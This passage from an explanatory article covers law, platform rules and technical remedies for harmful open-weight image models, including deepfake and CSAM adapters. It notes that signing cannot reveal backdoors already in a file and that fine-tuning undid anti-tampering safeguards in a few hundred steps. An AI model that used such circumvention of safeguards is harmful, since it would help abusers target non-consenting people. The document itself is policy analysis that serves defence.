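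The base developer can argue that the pictures required other people's modifications. It is debatable whether these were "significant", because an adapter takes minutes to train and a few clicks to load. The ban applies to AI systems, and a weights file may not count as one because it needs other software to make a picture. Some of these questions may become clearer, as the Commission is taking comments until 8 January 2027 on its draft guidelines for the bans.

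Lawmakers wrote in the regulation's introductory text that when people get around a safeguard, the provider should take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, such as open source. A developer that can't recall its weights might therefore satisfy the law by publishing a safer version and a warning, though the text doesn't say so.

The same text lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, filtering the output and detecting abuse. Only safeguards that change the weights stay with a model when someone downloads it. William Fry also expects that providers who rely only on contractual terms would struggle to show that their safeguards were adequate.

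On the day the bans took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps, which make nude pictures from ordinary photographs. These companies control how most people would find such an app. The models inside the apps may come from chains like the ones described here, but the Commission asked about the apps.

### Legal testing and UK law

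Sites and researchers can't test a model for child sexual abuse material in the usual way, by trying to generate it, if doing so is a crime. EU lawmakers addressed this by excluding from the ban cases in which national law provides a "without right" defence, meaning that the person had lawful authority to do what would otherwise be an offence. These cases, according to the EU, include legitimate testing of whether a system complies with the ban. The defence depends on each country's law, so a test may be lawful in one member state but not in another.

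The UK has created offences for making or supplying tools that generate fake intimate images. The Home Office published guidance for police on these offences, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, in October 2026. In 2025, the government also proposed an offence covering image models designed to produce child sexual abuse material, and a way for authorised organisations to test whether models can produce it.

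An offence defined by a tool's purpose fits an adapter advertised for undressing people in images. It fits inherited behaviour much less well, because someone who unknowingly publishes a merged model containing such an adapter supplies the same ability without that purpose.

### What hosting sites can enforce

Hosting sites can set stricter rules than the law does, but may fail to enforce them. When Hawkins and colleagues collected their data, Civitai already prohibited sexual images of identifiable people, yet it hosted thousands of celebrity models, many with sexual tags. Casper and colleagues write that Hugging Face and similar sites can also struggle to find and remove models that break their rules.

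Civitai tightened its policy on real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. These companies don't host models or inspect weights, but they can act much faster than a court because a site that can't take card payments loses income at once. They also have little reason to distinguish between a harmful model and a lawful one that might embarrass them, and a creator whose model is removed has no obvious way to appeal to a card company.

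When a site removes a model, people who have the file can upload it elsewhere. If they change its name and leave the parent field empty, the new site would have to recognise it by its contents.

### Five remedies and their weaknesses

A publisher could add a digital signature to each file, which is a code computed from the file with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. Users who check it would notice if an attacker had swapped a popular checkpoint for a doctored copy. The signature wouldn't reveal a backdoor that was already in the file when the publisher signed it. Fine-tuning also produces a new file, which needs its own signature from someone the next user may not know.

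Sites could also refuse uploads that don't name a parent. If the record included a checksum of each parent, it would identify the exact file even after its page was gone. People can lie or forget, like the hobbyist who no longer knew which models were in their merge. A site could catch some false entries by comparing the weights with those of the declared parent, though the methods are unproven on merges of image generators. Strict rules might also drive uploaders to sites with looser ones. But software that already fills in tags could add checksums with almost no extra work for the uploader, which would help people who want to keep good records but currently don't.

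A model's licence can extend its restrictions on use to the model's descendants. But uploaders often replace the licence with a more permissive one, and a developer who objects must first find the descendant and identify its owner. Casper and colleagues suggest that tracing a model's ancestry from its weights could help enforce licences. This would help against an identifiable company, but would do little when the uploader is anonymous. Licences also can't prevent behaviour that nobody knows a model has.

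Platform screening covers models whose makers ignore licences. The tests described earlier would produce many false alarms if harmful adapters are rare, and checking adapters one at a time can miss harmful combinations. Casper and colleagues list evaluating thousands of models as an open problem, because the models have different designs and new ones keep arriving. Sites could reduce the work by using family trees to choose which models to test first.

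Filtering the training data is the only one of the five measures that prevents the base model from learning the unwanted material. It looks attractive because removing knowledge afterwards works badly. Developers of methods designed to resist deliberate fine-tuning often report success against thousands of training examples, but Casper and colleagues found that independent testers could undo the best of these methods in several hundred steps, fewer than the about 1,000 steps in an ordinary DreamBooth run.

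Evidence on whether filtering works is mixed and comes mostly from language models. Filters that removed whole areas of science gave lasting protection, while filters aimed at toxic language or narrow topics did not. One filter used less than 1% of the compute needed for training but threw out many harmless documents. Another, applied to gpt-oss, was ineffective.

Image models can combine things they learned separately. A model trained on pictures of giraffes and purple cars may be able to draw a purple giraffe. Removing every illegal picture from the training data might therefore not stop a model from drawing illegal scenes, and a cautious developer might also have to leave out legal nudity or pictures of children. That would make the model less useful to people who want to illustrate children's books or draw classical statues. Filtering also doesn't change existing models, and a later fine-tuner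 can add the missing pictures.

### The case for open release

Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The harm from deepfake models also falls overwhelmingly on women who did not consent. A company that keeps its weights private can block users, correct a fault for everyone at once and withdraw a model. These are serious arguments against publishing weights, but a closed model can have hidden behaviour too, and outsiders have far fewer ways to find it.

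Most of the experiments in this field depended on public weights. Webster could test OpenJourney and Realistic Vision for copied training pictures because anyone could download the models, but outsiders couldn't have run the same test on Google's Imagen. Casper and colleagues give the example of the language model DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the most advanced ones. A company may examine its own models just as carefully, but the public has to trust the results it reports.

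Openness also lets people repair models they didn't make. AnaNoSleep could correct the word positions in CopperMix without permission or help from a company. Yu and colleagues' filter for memorised pictures works on an adapter's weights, which a user can't obtain from a service that only returns images. These repairs reach only people who look for them, but they can continue after a developer has gone out of business or lost interest in an old model.

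Many artists, small studios and university groups can afford to train an adapter, but few could afford to train a base model. If only companies with large budgets could change image models, those companies would decide which styles and subjects to support. Casper and colleagues cite the wider distribution of power as one of the main benefits of open weights, but they also note that the loss of central control makes the models hard to manage.
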